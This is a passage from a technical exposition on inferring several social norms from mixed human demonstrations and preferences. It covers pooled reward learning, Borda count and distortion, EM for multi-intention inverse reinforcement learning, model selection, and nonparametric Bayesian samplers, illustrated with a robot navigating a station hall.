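The winner also depends on which alternatives people compared, and more data does not change this. The paper gives an example from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 Americans on how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. It uses the responses of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party to estimate how each group scored each answer. When all answers were sampled equally often as alternatives, Borda count put "not too likely" first, although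 each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the sampling from some alternatives to others changed the Borda winner.

In the hall with three routes, the edge route has the highest Borda count only if the detour makes up more than a fifth of the alternatives in the data. If staff closed the detour on most days, the pooled norm would switch to the straight route even though no one's preferences had changed.

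Across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, sampling the alternatives differently could change the Borda ranking in 20% of cases and the top answer in 9%. Borda count and average reward agreed on most questions, perhaps because the groups gave similar answers.

For norms, the more serious problem is that Borda count replaces strength of feeling with rank. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the method scores an option, for each person, by the share of options that person likes less. An option at the bottom of someone's list therefore gets the same score whether that person finds it dull or unforgivable. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly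 but greatly harms the few who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that gave full weight to extreme preferences could end up serving whoever felt most strongly.

The theorem assumes that each option has its own separate score, which is often false in IRL, where the reward is usually a weighted sum of a few features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a pooled fit of this kind can rank two options in the wrong order even when everyone agrees about them. The same weights determine every comparison, so the fit may get the unanimous one wrong in order to match the others better.

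### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage. They scale each person's utility for each option to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that everyone follows the noisy-choice model. A method's distortion is then the worst case of this ratio:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

A distortion of 1 means people lose nothing, and a distortion of 2 means they may get only half of what they could have had.

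Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes one anonymous comparison. Suppose β is 4.6, so people pick an option worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. Suppose also that 19% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, and every comparison splits 50:50. The special option is worth 0.19 on average and each of the others 0.08, but a method can only guess which option is special, and with many options it will usually guess wrong.

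Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 4.6, this lower limit is about 2.3. The proven guarantee for the pooled reward function is weaker, at the square of that number, or about 5.5. When developers also require the tuned model to stay close to the original, as they usually do, the pooled method's distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lower limit with or without that requirement. It skips the reward function and looks for a policy, possibly randomized, that no other permitted policy beats on average in direct comparisons.

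Nash learning still gives everyone the same policy, which can do well on average but badly for a particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, trained several methods on the comparisons, and measured distortion in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 under Nash learning, 1.25 under another method that ignored groups, and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Compared with random serving, both trained methods raised average satisfaction but lowered it in several groups. A policy that took group membership into account lowered the worst-off group's distortion to 1.08.

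Distortion compares a policy with the best average, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that only a weighted average gives comparison data a well-defined target. By this standard, the pooled robot makes no mistake in the 80–20 hall, because crossing is also the best choice on average. A better fit would not settle whether an average is the right standard when 20 people are praying.

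### When one norm is enough

Pooling is the right choice more often than these examples suggest, most clearly when the differences between people are mostly noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks the options in the same order as their average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Ordinary carelessness roughly fits these conditions, since a distracted traveler may misjudge any route. A minority norm doesn't fit them, because the 20 people object strongly to one route and not to the others.

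A second reason to pool is a shortage of data. If each person leaves one short trace, the system has little basis for assigning that person to a type, and splitting the data makes every estimate less certain. Brodkey and colleagues prove guarantees in which a group's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of members observed. A group that makes up 4% of the population therefore has about five times the error of the whole population. A separate norm for that group may be less accurate than the pooled one, at least until the system has observed more of its members.

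Pooling also does little harm when people largely agree. Brodkey and colleagues show that a group's distortion approaches 1 when its members share a favorite option and the data are plentiful. This supports pooling within a group even when designers decide against pooling across groups.

Some questions call for one standard. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives truth and safety as cases where a broadly accepted answer may matter more than individual preferences. If a few travelers habitually step over the yellow line at the platform edge, the robot should not learn this as their norm and join them. The designers have to make this judgment themselves, because habitual rule-breakers and members of a minority can produce very similar demonstrations.

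### How to tell that the pooled norm misfits

The designers can test a pooled norm without fitting a more complicated model. The simplest test is to vary the situation, as with the barriers, and look for rates that one curve cannot fit. The test needs at least three detour lengths, because a curve with an adjustable β will match the rates at any two.

If people choose between pairs drawn from three options, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* supplies another test. For a single noisy chooser, going around the three options in either direction gives the same product:

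P(1 beats 2) · P(2 beats 3) · P(3 beats 1) = P(1 beats 3) · P(3 beats 2) · P(2 beats 1)

A mixture can break this equality. For example, suppose three equal groups almost always choose by the rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Option 1 then beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each about two-thirds of the time, so the product on the left is 0.30 and the one on the right is 0.04. Milder disagreements are much harder to detect. In the paper's example, two equally common types score the options 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4, and the products are 0.048 and 0.049. The three groups who disagree about summaries pass the test exactly, because their preferences balance. Passing is therefore very little evidence that the data came from one noisy chooser, although a clear failure rules that out.

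Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a measure that works on large datasets. Their method learns a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. A statistic called r² gives the share of the total variation that comes from differences between options, and the rest comes from hidden context. They tested the method on pairs of chatbot answers, half judged by raters for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data also blended the two standards. Given prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, it scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on harmlessness alone and 52% for one trained on helpfulness alone.

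A low r² can be a sign of lasting differences between people, but random inconsistency lowers it too. If the designers have data on repeated trips by the same people, they can use it to tell the two apart.

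## Fitting several norms at once

Suppose repeated trips show that people in the station hall differ in a lasting way, so that no single penalty describes them. The robot's designers then don't know which group each person belongs to or what penalty fits each group. They could fit the penalties if they knew the groups, but to work out which group each person probably belongs to, they would need to know the penalties already.

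Expectation-maximization (EM) gets around this by starting from a guess and solving the two problems in turn until the answers settle. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues were the first to use it for IRL with several reward functions, and many later methods change only one part of their version.

### Two alternating steps

The designers first choose the number of types, K, which is a separate problem. They give each type a starting share ρ and a starting reward function with weights θ. The E-step then estimates which type produced each trace. It begins with the probability of the trace under each type, which is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

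P(trace i | θⱼ) = πⱼ(s₁, a₁) · πⱼ(s₂, a₂) · …

πⱼ(s, a) = exp(β · Qⱼ(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Qⱼ(s, a′))

Here πⱼ(s, a) is the chance that someone of type j takes action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. Qⱼ(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the rewards the person can expect afterward, with later rewards counting for less. The formula applies the noisy-choice model at every step instead of once to the whole trace. For a trip with a single decision, like those in the station hall, the two versions are the same.

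Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into responsibilities:

zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ · P(trace i | θⱼ) / (ρ₁ · P(trace i | θ₁) + … + ρ_K · P(trace i | θ_K))

The M-step uses the responsibilities to update the types. A type's new share is its average responsibility over all N traces. Its new reward weights are those that make the traces most probable when each trace counts in proportion to its responsibility:

ρⱼ = (z₁ⱼ + … + z_Nⱼ) / N

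θⱼ = the θ that maximizes Σᵢ zᵢⱼ · log P(trace i | θ)

Both updates serve one goal, which is to maximize the log-likelihood of all the traces:

Σᵢ log(ρ₁ · P(trace i | θ₁) + … + ρ_K · P(trace i | θ_K))

This is hard to do directly, because inside the logarithm of a sum the best reward function for one type depends on all the others. If every trace had a label, only one term of each sum would remain and the designers could fit each type separately. EM instead maximizes the average value that the labeled log-likelihood would have, given the current responsibilities:

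Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ · log ρⱼ + Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ · log P(trace i | θⱼ)

The first part contains only the shares, and the second contains only the reward functions, with a separate sum for each type. Apart from a constant, the whole expression never exceeds the true log-likelihood and equals it at the current estimates. Raising the expression from there therefore raises the log-likelihood by at least as much, so an iteration cannot make the fit worse.

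### Why the refit can use any single-reward method

The sum for type j is the same quantity that a maximum-likelihood IRL method maximizes for a single demonstrator, except that each trace is weighted by its responsibility. A trace with a responsibility of 0.67 counts as two-thirds of a trace. The designers can therefore take an existing IRL program that accepts weights and run it once for each type.

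The E-step needs only the probabilities of actions, so a program that learns those directly, without producing a reward function, will also work. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) keeps the same two steps but uses neural networks for the reward functions. The refit could also train a reward model on annotators' comparisons of a language model's answers.

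However, the fit is guaranteed never to get worse only if the refit raises the weighted likelihood. Some IRL methods have a different objective, such as matching how often demonstrators encounter each feature, and using one of them in EM removes the guarantee.

### One iteration in the station hall

Start with the true values for the hall: a majority of 80% with no penalty and a minority of 20% with a penalty of 6. Someone takes the detour. The responsibility of the minority type is

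0.2 × 0.982 / (0.2 × 0.982 + 0.8 × 0.119) = 0.67

Minority members are much more likely to take the detour, but the majority is four times as large, so one detour is only moderate evidence that a demonstrator belongs to the minority. A single crossing is much stronger evidence that the demonstrator belongs to the majority, and gives the minority type a responsibility of 0.005.

If the designers know that several trips belong to one person, they can multiply the probabilities of the trips before applying Bayes' rule. Three detours in three trips give a 0.993 probability that the person belongs to the minority. Two detours and one crossing give only 0.26, because minority members cross 2% of the time.

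For the refit, the hall needs no IRL program. If w is a type's weighted detour rate, meaning the share of the trips credited to it that were detours, its new penalty is 2 plus the log-odds of that rate:

penalty = 2 + ln(w / (1 − w))

Now suppose the designers don't know the true values. They have records of 100 people who each made three trips, and they start by guessing that there are two equally common types with penalties of 1 and 3. Those penalties imply detour rates of 0.27 and 0.73. The E-step gives these results for the type with the higher penalty:

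| Detours in three trips | People | Responsibility | People credited to the type | Their detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.27 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.73 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.95 | 18.1 | 54.3 |
| Total (unrounded) | 100 | – | 29.5 | 66.1 |

The type's new share is 29.5%. It is credited with 88.6 trips, 66.1 of them detours, so its detour rate is 0.745 and its new penalty is 3.07. The remaining 211.4 trips include 20.9 detours, a rate of 0.099, so the other type's new penalty is −0.21. The designers then start the next iteration by recomputing the responsibilities with the new values.

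| Iteration | Share of the higher-penalty type | Higher penalty | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.07 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 27% | 3.59 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 22% | 4.82 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 20% | 5.59 | −0.05 |
| Final | 20% | 5.97 | −0.02 |

EM recovers both penalties and the 80–20 split without labels. After five iterations, the estimated split is close to its final value, but the higher penalty is still too low by more than 1. At penalties this high, the detour rate is already near 100%, so even a large change in the penalty barely changes the fit. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) lists slow convergence among the method's disadvantages.

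### What a poor starting point does

If the designers start both types with the same penalty, EM never separates them. Each demonstrator's responsibilities equal the starting shares, so both types refit to the same detour rate of 29% and the same penalty of 1.10, which is the pooled norm. Later iterations don't change this penalty. A type that starts with a share of zero also stays at zero.

Data with one trip per person cause a different problem. Suppose the designers have 29 detours and 71 crossings from 100 people and make the same starting guess as before. After one iteration, the fitted mixture has 60% of people with a penalty of 0.10 and 40% with a penalty of 2.10. It predicts exactly 29% detours, so EM stops. Single trips don't determine the mixture, so a different starting guess would have led to a different mixture that fits the data equally well.

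The same thing happens if the designers have three trips per person but compute a responsibility for each trip separately, as in the 2011 model, because this discards the only information that distinguishes these mixtures. For norms, the E-step should therefore compute one responsibility for each person from all of that person's traces.

### The puddle and highway experiments

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on 12 traces from a grid of 25 cells with puddles in the middle. Five traces came from a walker who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They allowed five types and ran ten iterations. EM produced two distinct policies and three copies of them, so the extra types did not add intentions that neither walker had.

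The method also preserved uncertainty about ambiguous traces. One trace from the walker who ignored puddles could have come from either walker, and after the first iteration it had a 0.3 probability of belonging to the one who avoided them. Forcing each trace into one group would have hidden this uncertainty.

Copies of a type make the shares misleading. If two types in the station hall each had a penalty near 6 and a share of 10%, a designer who looked at them separately would think the norm was half as common as it is. Designers should add the shares of types that behave alike before deciding whether a norm is too rare to matter.

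The second experiment used a simulated three-lane highway with an off-road lane on each side. One person imitated four driving styles:

| Style | Other cars | Going off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | avoids them | avoids it |
| Student | avoids them | doesn't mind |
| Demolition | hits every one | avoids it |
| Nasty | hits every one | doesn't mind |

The system was then given a new trace in the student's style and had to drive well by the student's standards. With six types allowed, EM did much better than a learner that fitted one reward function to all the data, and better than one that ignored the earlier data and learned only from the new trace.

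Vroman reran the experiment with 12 traces of 60 steps, five types and five iterations, and measured how much value the learned policy lost compared with the student's own. The loss was 0.32 when EM used a maximum-likelihood refit, 0.44 when it used a related method based on maximum entropy, and 1.45 when a single reward function was fitted to all the data. The other five refit methods gave losses between 1.37 and 1.78, and four of them did worse than the single reward function.

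Any single-reward method can therefore be used in EM, but many are a poor choice. The two that succeeded both maximize likelihood, as EM's refitting step requires. The experiment was also easy, since drivers who hit every car are simple to tell from drivers who avoid them. A norm about one corner of a station hall affects much less of a person's behavior, so the people who follow it would probably be harder to tell from those who don't.

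### Local optima and restarts

Even with informative data, EM can settle on a local optimum, a fit that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Mathematicians have studied this problem most closely for mixtures of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. In *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) prove that bad local optima can exist with three or more components, even when the components are equally common, well separated and round. They also show that the probability that EM reaches a bad solution from a random start approaches 1 as the number of components grows.

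*Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Chen and Xi, 2020) shows that in these bad solutions, one fitted component typically sits at the average of several true ones, while several other fitted components share a single true one. If reward mixtures behave similarly, this is a serious risk for minority norms. With one majority norm and two minority norms, a fit could have the correct number of types but use two of them for slightly different versions of the majority norm and merge the minority norms into a third type that describes neither group.

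Two equally common Gaussian components have no bad local optima, but Chen and Xi note that unequal shares can create them. The result for equal shares therefore doesn't cover a hall split 80–20.

The usual remedy, which *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) recommends, is to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Mena (2026), in *On model-based clustering with entropic optimal transport*, warns that restarts and careful starting values are not guaranteed to work. Mena's alternative, Sinkhorn-EM, changes only the E-step, adjusting the responsibilities so that each type's average responsibility equals its current share. This prevents one type from taking over traces that belong to others. Each iteration takes longer, but for Gaussian mixtures the method avoids many bad solutions. It needs a separate step to learn the shares. If the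 designers fixed them in advance and guessed 5% for a norm that 20% of people follow, the method would have to assign most of those people to other norms.

### Starting from clusters

*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) replaces the random start with a quick clustering of the traces. It adds up the features of each trace, such as the distance covered on each kind of ground, and groups traces with similar totals using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The size of each cluster sets one type's starting share. That type's starting reward weights are either the cluster's average features or the weights found by fitting a reward function to the cluster. EM then runs as usual.

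They tested this on randomly generated grids with three kinds of ground. Each simulated walker preferred one kind and lost a lot of reward on the others. The averages below come from 100 repetitions with 100 training traces each. A clustering error of 0 means perfect agreement with the true groups. The last column shows how much value the learned reward functions lose compared with the true ones.

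| Start | Iterations | Time | Clustering error | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 137 s | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clusters, average features | 5.1 | 22 s | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Clusters, fitted rewards | 3.4 | 33 s | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels supplied | – | – | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Random starts and cluster starts led to fits with nearly the same likelihood on new traces, but the random starts sorted the walkers much less accurately. The restart with the highest likelihood may therefore not be the one with the right groups. For norm learning, this result matters more than the savings in time, though those are large.

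Snoswell and colleagues also applied the method to taxi trips in Porto, on a map with 292,604 road segments. Starting from fitted rewards cut the average training time from 198 to 68 minutes. Starting from average features took 243 minutes, longer than a random start, which they attribute to poor separation between the drivers' behaviors. Nobody knows the true groups in this dataset, so the results can show that the method saves time but not that it finds the right types.

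The k-means start still worked well when some types were much rarer than others. A start that gave each trace partial membership in several clusters was particularly sensitive to unequal cluster sizes, and Snoswell and colleagues advise against it when the sizes are unknown. They also tried their start with an IRL method that clusters people instead of traces. The improvement was small and not statistically significant, possibly because knowing who produced each trace had already made the problem easier.

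Clustering people by behavior may fail to group them by norm, because people who share a norm may behave differently for other reasons, and those differences may be larger than the ones the norm causes. In the station hall, k-means on whole traces would probably separate people heading for the platforms from people heading for the kiosk. The designers would do better to compare people with the same start and destination, and to cluster on features that the norm could affect, such as steps inside the prayer area.

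Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and finish the clustering before fitting any rewards. They argue that when the two tasks depend on each other, a failure in one spreads to the other, making it hard to tell which one failed. Their method outperformed a neural network method that learns clusters and rewards together. But on a simulated robot arm with six intended modes of behavior, it found 12 clusters, because the arm could carry out each mode with its elbow bent either way.

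Mone and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the extra clusters reflect real differences in movement. To learn norms, however, designers would also need to compare the fitted rewards and merge clusters that differ only in habit, because people who pass a pillar on different sides may follow the same norm.

### Student behavior with 142 features

The original method must calculate the value of every action in every situation, which is practical only in a small environment that the designers can simulate. Real records often contain many continuous measurements and come without a simulator. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a 2026 dissertation, Islam handles such data with EM-EDM, which keeps the responsibilities and shares but refits each type by energy-based distribution matching. This technique learns action probabilities from recorded data alone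 and also accounts for which situations demonstrators tend to reach.

The data came from undergraduates who used an online tutor for probability theory. Before each problem, students chose to solve it alone, study a worked solution or solve it with the program. Islam described each situation with 142 features, such as the average time per step, whereas an earlier study that applied EM to student data used 17 discrete features. Islam kept the 53 of 128 students who moved to a higher performance group between two tests or stayed in the top group.

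The table compares EM-EDM with the same technique limited to one type. The scores are AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Test | One type | Several types |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on 53 students | 0.836 | 0.877 |
| Trained on 24 students, tested on 29 from a later semester | 0.789 | 0.871 |

The advantage was larger for the later semester, which suggests that the types were not specific to one class. But the four types in the first test had only 25, 13, 11 and 4 students, and two of the five types in the second had only 2 training students each. With so little data and 142 features, a small type may reflect a real strategy or just a few unusual students.

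Anyone who repeats this kind of test should assign each new person to a type from their early choices and score the predictions on their later ones. If the same choices are used for both, adding types will make the predictions look better even when the types are meaningless.

EM-EDM produces a policy for each type, not a list of reward weights. The policy is enough to predict what a student will do next. The robot's designers would also want to know whether a group avoids the prayer area because of a penalty there, and they would need a further step to infer that from the policy.

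Another recent variant, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), gives each step of a trace its own responsibilities, as the model of the thirsty and tired mice did, but calculates them from the context at that step.

### Signs of a bad fit

A drop in the likelihood from one iteration to the next is the easiest warning to spot. An exact maximum-likelihood refit cannot lower the likelihood, so either the program has an error or the refit is maximizing something else.

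The designers should also compare the restarts instead of keeping only the best one. If several runs have nearly the same likelihood but sort people differently, either the data don't determine the grouping or EM has found local optima that likelihood alone cannot rank. Two types with nearly identical behavior are harmless duplicates if every other type predicts its members well, but if another type predicts its members poorly, it may have merged two norms.

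One problem visible in the fitted numbers is a penalty that grows with each iteration. This happens when everyone credited to a type takes the detour on every trip, because the weighted detour rate is then 1 and its log-odds are infinite. The designers can then tell from the data only that the penalty is large, so they should cap it or use a prior that makes extreme values less probable.

If everyone's responsibilities are close to the shares, EM hasn't separated the demonstrators by type. Long traces can push responsibilities too close to 0 or 1. If each of 100 steps is 10% more probable under one type than under another, the whole trace is almost 14,000 times more probable under that type, and its responsibility is practically 1. A small model error that recurs at every step could produce the same certainty about the wrong type.

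Finally, the designers can check what each model predicts about individual people. A single penalty fitted to the 300 trips predicts that about 2 people in 100 will take the detour all three times, but 19 did. The two-type model's perfect match to the four counts is not evidence for it, because the model has three adjustable numbers and only three of the counts can vary independently. The fourth is fixed because the counts must add up to 100.

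The true 80–20 mixture and the 60–40 mixture that EM found from single trips fit the original data equally well, but they predict different behavior in a new situation. When a barrier raises the cost of the detour from 2 to 4, the true mixture predicts that 19% of people will still take it, while the EM mixture predicts 6%.

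## Choosing how many types to allow

EM recovered the two penalties in the station hall only because the designers set the number of types to two. In a real hall, they would not know this number. They can run EM with different numbers of types and compare the results, use a method that infers the number along with the norms, or drop types and estimate a separate norm for each person.

### Too few types and too many

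Suppose 70 people in the hall have no norm about the prayer area, 20 always keep out of it, and 10 keep out only during services. If the designers allow two types, the fit must merge the 10 with one of the other groups. If it merges them with the majority, their norm is lost, and the robot may cross during a service in front of people who object. If it merges them with the 20, that group's penalty for entering the area falls, because the 10 walk through it at other hours.

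With too many types, EM may produce harmless copies of the same type, as it did in the puddle experiment. It is more serious if EM splits people who share a norm by some other trait, such as walking speed. The norm then looks rarer than it is, and there is less data for fitting it.

Differences in randomness can cause such splits. Zhu and colleagues, whose TRAIL-IRL model gives each trace one label for reward and another for randomness, simulated 300 walkers with two goals and two levels of randomness. They scored the groupings by the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true groups and about 0 for chance. TRAIL-IRL scored 0.97, while an ordinary mixture with one shared level of randomness scored 0.50, even with four types. With each true reward function scaled to length 1, the mixture's average error in the reward functions was 0.71, against 0.02 for TRAIL-IRL.

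Mone and colleagues varied the assumed number of types in simulated robot tasks. When the number was too low or too high, clustering got worse, and so did the learned rewards.

### Comparing fits with different numbers of types

Designers cannot choose the number of types by comparing the likelihood of the traces used for fitting, because adding a type never lowers the best achievable likelihood. Held-out likelihood is a better guide. The designers fit each mixture to some of the people and then compute the probability it assigns to the other people's traces. They should hold out all of a person's traces together, since any left in the fitting data would reveal a lot about the ones held out.

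In the 80–20 hall with three trips per person, the two-type fit would typically make the records of 20 new people about 4,000 times more probable than the one-type fit would. Adding more types would barely raise that probability, so the designers could stop at two.

If data are too scarce to set some aside, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges each model for its adjustable numbers instead:

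BIC = −2 · log-likelihood + d · ln(N)

Here d is the number of adjustable numbers and N is the number of independent records, which in the hall means people. The lowest BIC wins. The counts of detours from the 100 people with three trips each give the following:

| Types | Log-likelihood | Adjustable numbers | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −152.1 | 1 | 308.8 |
| 2 | −110.6 | 3 | 235.1 |
| 3 | −110.6 | 5 | 244.3 |

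BIC favors two types over one by a wide margin. It also favors two over three, but this is weaker evidence, because two types already match the four counts exactly and a third cannot improve the fit. Three types would require fitting three penalties and two shares, so the designers would need at least five trips per person, or trips with different detour lengths, to find a third norm this way.

In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, BIC found the right numbers of reward types and randomness levels in 90% to 100% of runs, and every error was one class too many. Each run had 300 traces of 1,000 steps from a world that matched the model, far more data than a station would have. The results were less clear for their real data, 140 autumn journeys by white storks. With one level of randomness for all birds, three reward types had the best BIC. With three levels, four types had the best BIC, but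 by only 1.75 over three types, so the number of types selected depended on how many randomness levels the model allowed.

Comparing the groupings from different restarts, for example by the adjusted Rand index (ARI), also helps with choosing the number of types. If the model has more types than the data support, the extra type tends to differ from one restart to the next. Researchers can also refit the model without a random tenth of the demonstrators and check whether the same types reappear.

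None of these tests distinguishes norms from habits. A mixture that separates fast walkers from slow ones may predict behavior better on every restart, so the designers still have to merge types that differ only in habit.

### A prior without a fixed number

A Bayesian method can avoid choosing the number in advance by using a Dirichlet process, a prior over mixtures with no upper limit on the number of types. The prior follows from an ordinary mixture with K types. Suppose that before seeing any data the designers treat each type as if it already had α/K imaginary members, where α is called the concentration parameter (it has nothing to do with the non-binary share, which used the same letter). In technical terms, the shares have a Dirichlet prior. If N people have been sorted and n_k of them are in type k, the probability that the next person belongs to type k is

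P(type k) = (n_k + α/K) / (N + α)

Now let K grow without limit. The imaginary members of any one type shrink to nothing, so each type that has real members gets

P(existing type k) = n_k / (N + α)

These probabilities add up to N / (N + α). The rest belongs to the infinitely many types that are still empty, and it is the chance that the next person opens a new one:

P(new type) = α / (N + α)

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) gives this derivation for IRL. The rule is called the Chinese restaurant process. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) explains the name with a restaurant that has infinitely many tables. Each customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or takes an empty one with probability proportional to α.

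The concentration parameter, α, sets how many types to expect before seeing any behavior. For 100 people, the average is 5.2 types if α is 1 and 15.7 if α is 5. Most types are small, because most newcomers join types that are already large.

### When a new type opens in the station hall

If α is 1, there is no penalty, and the method has already put 80 people in the majority type, the prior odds are 80 to 1 that the next person belongs to that type rather than a new one. A new type becomes the more probable choice only if the person's behavior is more than 80 times as likely under it as under the majority type.

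The probability of a detour is 0.98 with a penalty of 6 and 0.12 with no penalty, so each detour favors the penalty of 6 by a factor of 8.2. Even if the new type had exactly the right penalty, two detours would give a factor of only 68, and the person would more likely stay with the majority. Three detours give a factor of 559 and a probability of 0.87 for the new type.

Nobody knows the new type's penalty in advance, so how well it explains the behavior has to be averaged over all the penalties it might have. If every detour rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the factors fall to 23 for two detours and 148 for three. Three trips are still enough to make a new type the better explanation, though its probability falls to 0.65.

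The next person who always detours has an easier case, since there is now an existing type with a suitable penalty.

### Choi and Kim's sampler

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, combine this prior with IRL to learn several reward functions at once. Their method produces a long series of samples, each a complete guess at who belongs to which type and what each type's reward weights are. One round works as follows:

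1. Take one trace and propose a type for it by the restaurant rule, ignoring the behavior in the trace. If the proposal is a new type, draw its reward weights from the prior.
2. Accept the proposal with probability min(1, P(trace | proposed type) / P(trace | current type)). Otherwise leave the trace where it is.
3. When every trace has had its turn, propose new reward weights r* for each type and accept or reject them by a similar rule.

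The new weights in step 3 come from the old ones by a small move uphill plus random noise:

r* = r + (τ²/2) · ∇log f(r) + τ · ε

Here f(r) is the probability of the type's traces multiplied by the prior probability of the weights, ε is a standard normal draw for each weight, and τ sets the size of the move. This move takes much less computation than solving a full IRL problem for every type in every round, as EM does. On a grid with 10 traces per reward function, the sampler converged in much less computing time than EM.

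The two steps for a trace produce the right balance between group size and fit. This example follows the person with three detours and assumes that any new type has the right penalty. While the person is in the majority type, the sampler proposes a new type once in 81 rounds and always accepts it. Once the person is alone in a new type, the sampler proposes a return to the majority in 80 of 81 rounds but accepts only one of these proposals in 559. The person therefore spends about seven times as many rounds in the new type as in the majority, which matches the ratio of 559 to 80.

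It also means the sampler can be slow to find a small group, because it must first make a rare proposal and then happen to draw a reasonable penalty.

Besides finding a single grouping, designers can use the samples to estimate the probability that two people share a type, which is the fraction of samples in which they do. A new trace also has a prior probability of α / (N + α) of coming from a type that nobody has shown before. The EM version of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues doesn't allow for new types, so it describes every new person as a blend of existing ones.

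### Why EM did badly with the correct number

Choi and Kim compared the methods on a simulated three-lane highway with three drivers. Two prefer to drive fast and avoid collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third prefers to drive slowly and hit other cars. Each driver supplied three traces of 40 steps. The results are averages over ten datasets, and a lower loss of value is better.

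| Method | Value lost, observed drivers | Value lost, new trace | Types used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for each trace | 0.52 | 0.41 | – |
| EM, up to 3 types | 4.53 | 4.14 | 2.20 |
| EM, up to 6 types | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3.10 |
| Sampler, uniform prior on rewards | 0.35 | 0.32 | 3.30 |
| Sampler, normal prior on rewards | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3.10 |

EM did worst when given the correct number of types, three. On average it used only 2.20 of them, so in many of the datasets it gave drivers with different aims the same reward function. Choi and Kim attribute this to local optima. If two of the three types start near the same driver, the other two drivers have to share the third. With six types, each driver is more likely to have one nearby at the start. Separate fits did better than either version of EM, even though each had only 40 steps to learn from, because they could not merge drivers.

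The sampler pooled the traces of similar drivers and could add a new type at any time, so a poor starting point did less harm.

Four players with different styles each supplied three traces from the video game *Mario Bros*. EM failed to group the traces by player even after 100 restarts. The sampler produced five types and put one trace with the wrong player. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, had the same trouble with EM on a simulated road with aggressive and evasive drivers. EM often put all the drivers in one cluster when given the correct number of clusters, two.

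Designers who use EM should therefore allow more types than they expect, then merge those whose reward functions lead to similar behavior. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* recommends this approach, starting with a large number of types.

### Reward functions that are not weighted sums

Choi and Kim's reward function is a weighted sum of features, so it cannot represent every norm. If people keep out of the prayer area only when at least four others are praying there, no fixed weight per worshipper describes their behavior.

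Bighashdel and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a neural network. All types share the lower layers, which turn raw observations into useful features, and each type has its own small output layer that scores them. A new type therefore needs only a new output layer. The restaurant rule supplies the prior, and the method draws one type for each trace from its responsibilities before updating the network. (A second version uses proposals like Choi and Kim's. It takes less time per round but more time overall.)

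One test used a grid of 1,024 cells in two colors, where a cell's reward depends on whether exactly four or exactly five cells in its neighborhood have a certain color. With three reward functions, the network lost significantly less value than Choi and Kim's sampler or EM. The other two methods could not have represented these rewards even with perfect labels, so this comparison does not show that the network is better at finding types.

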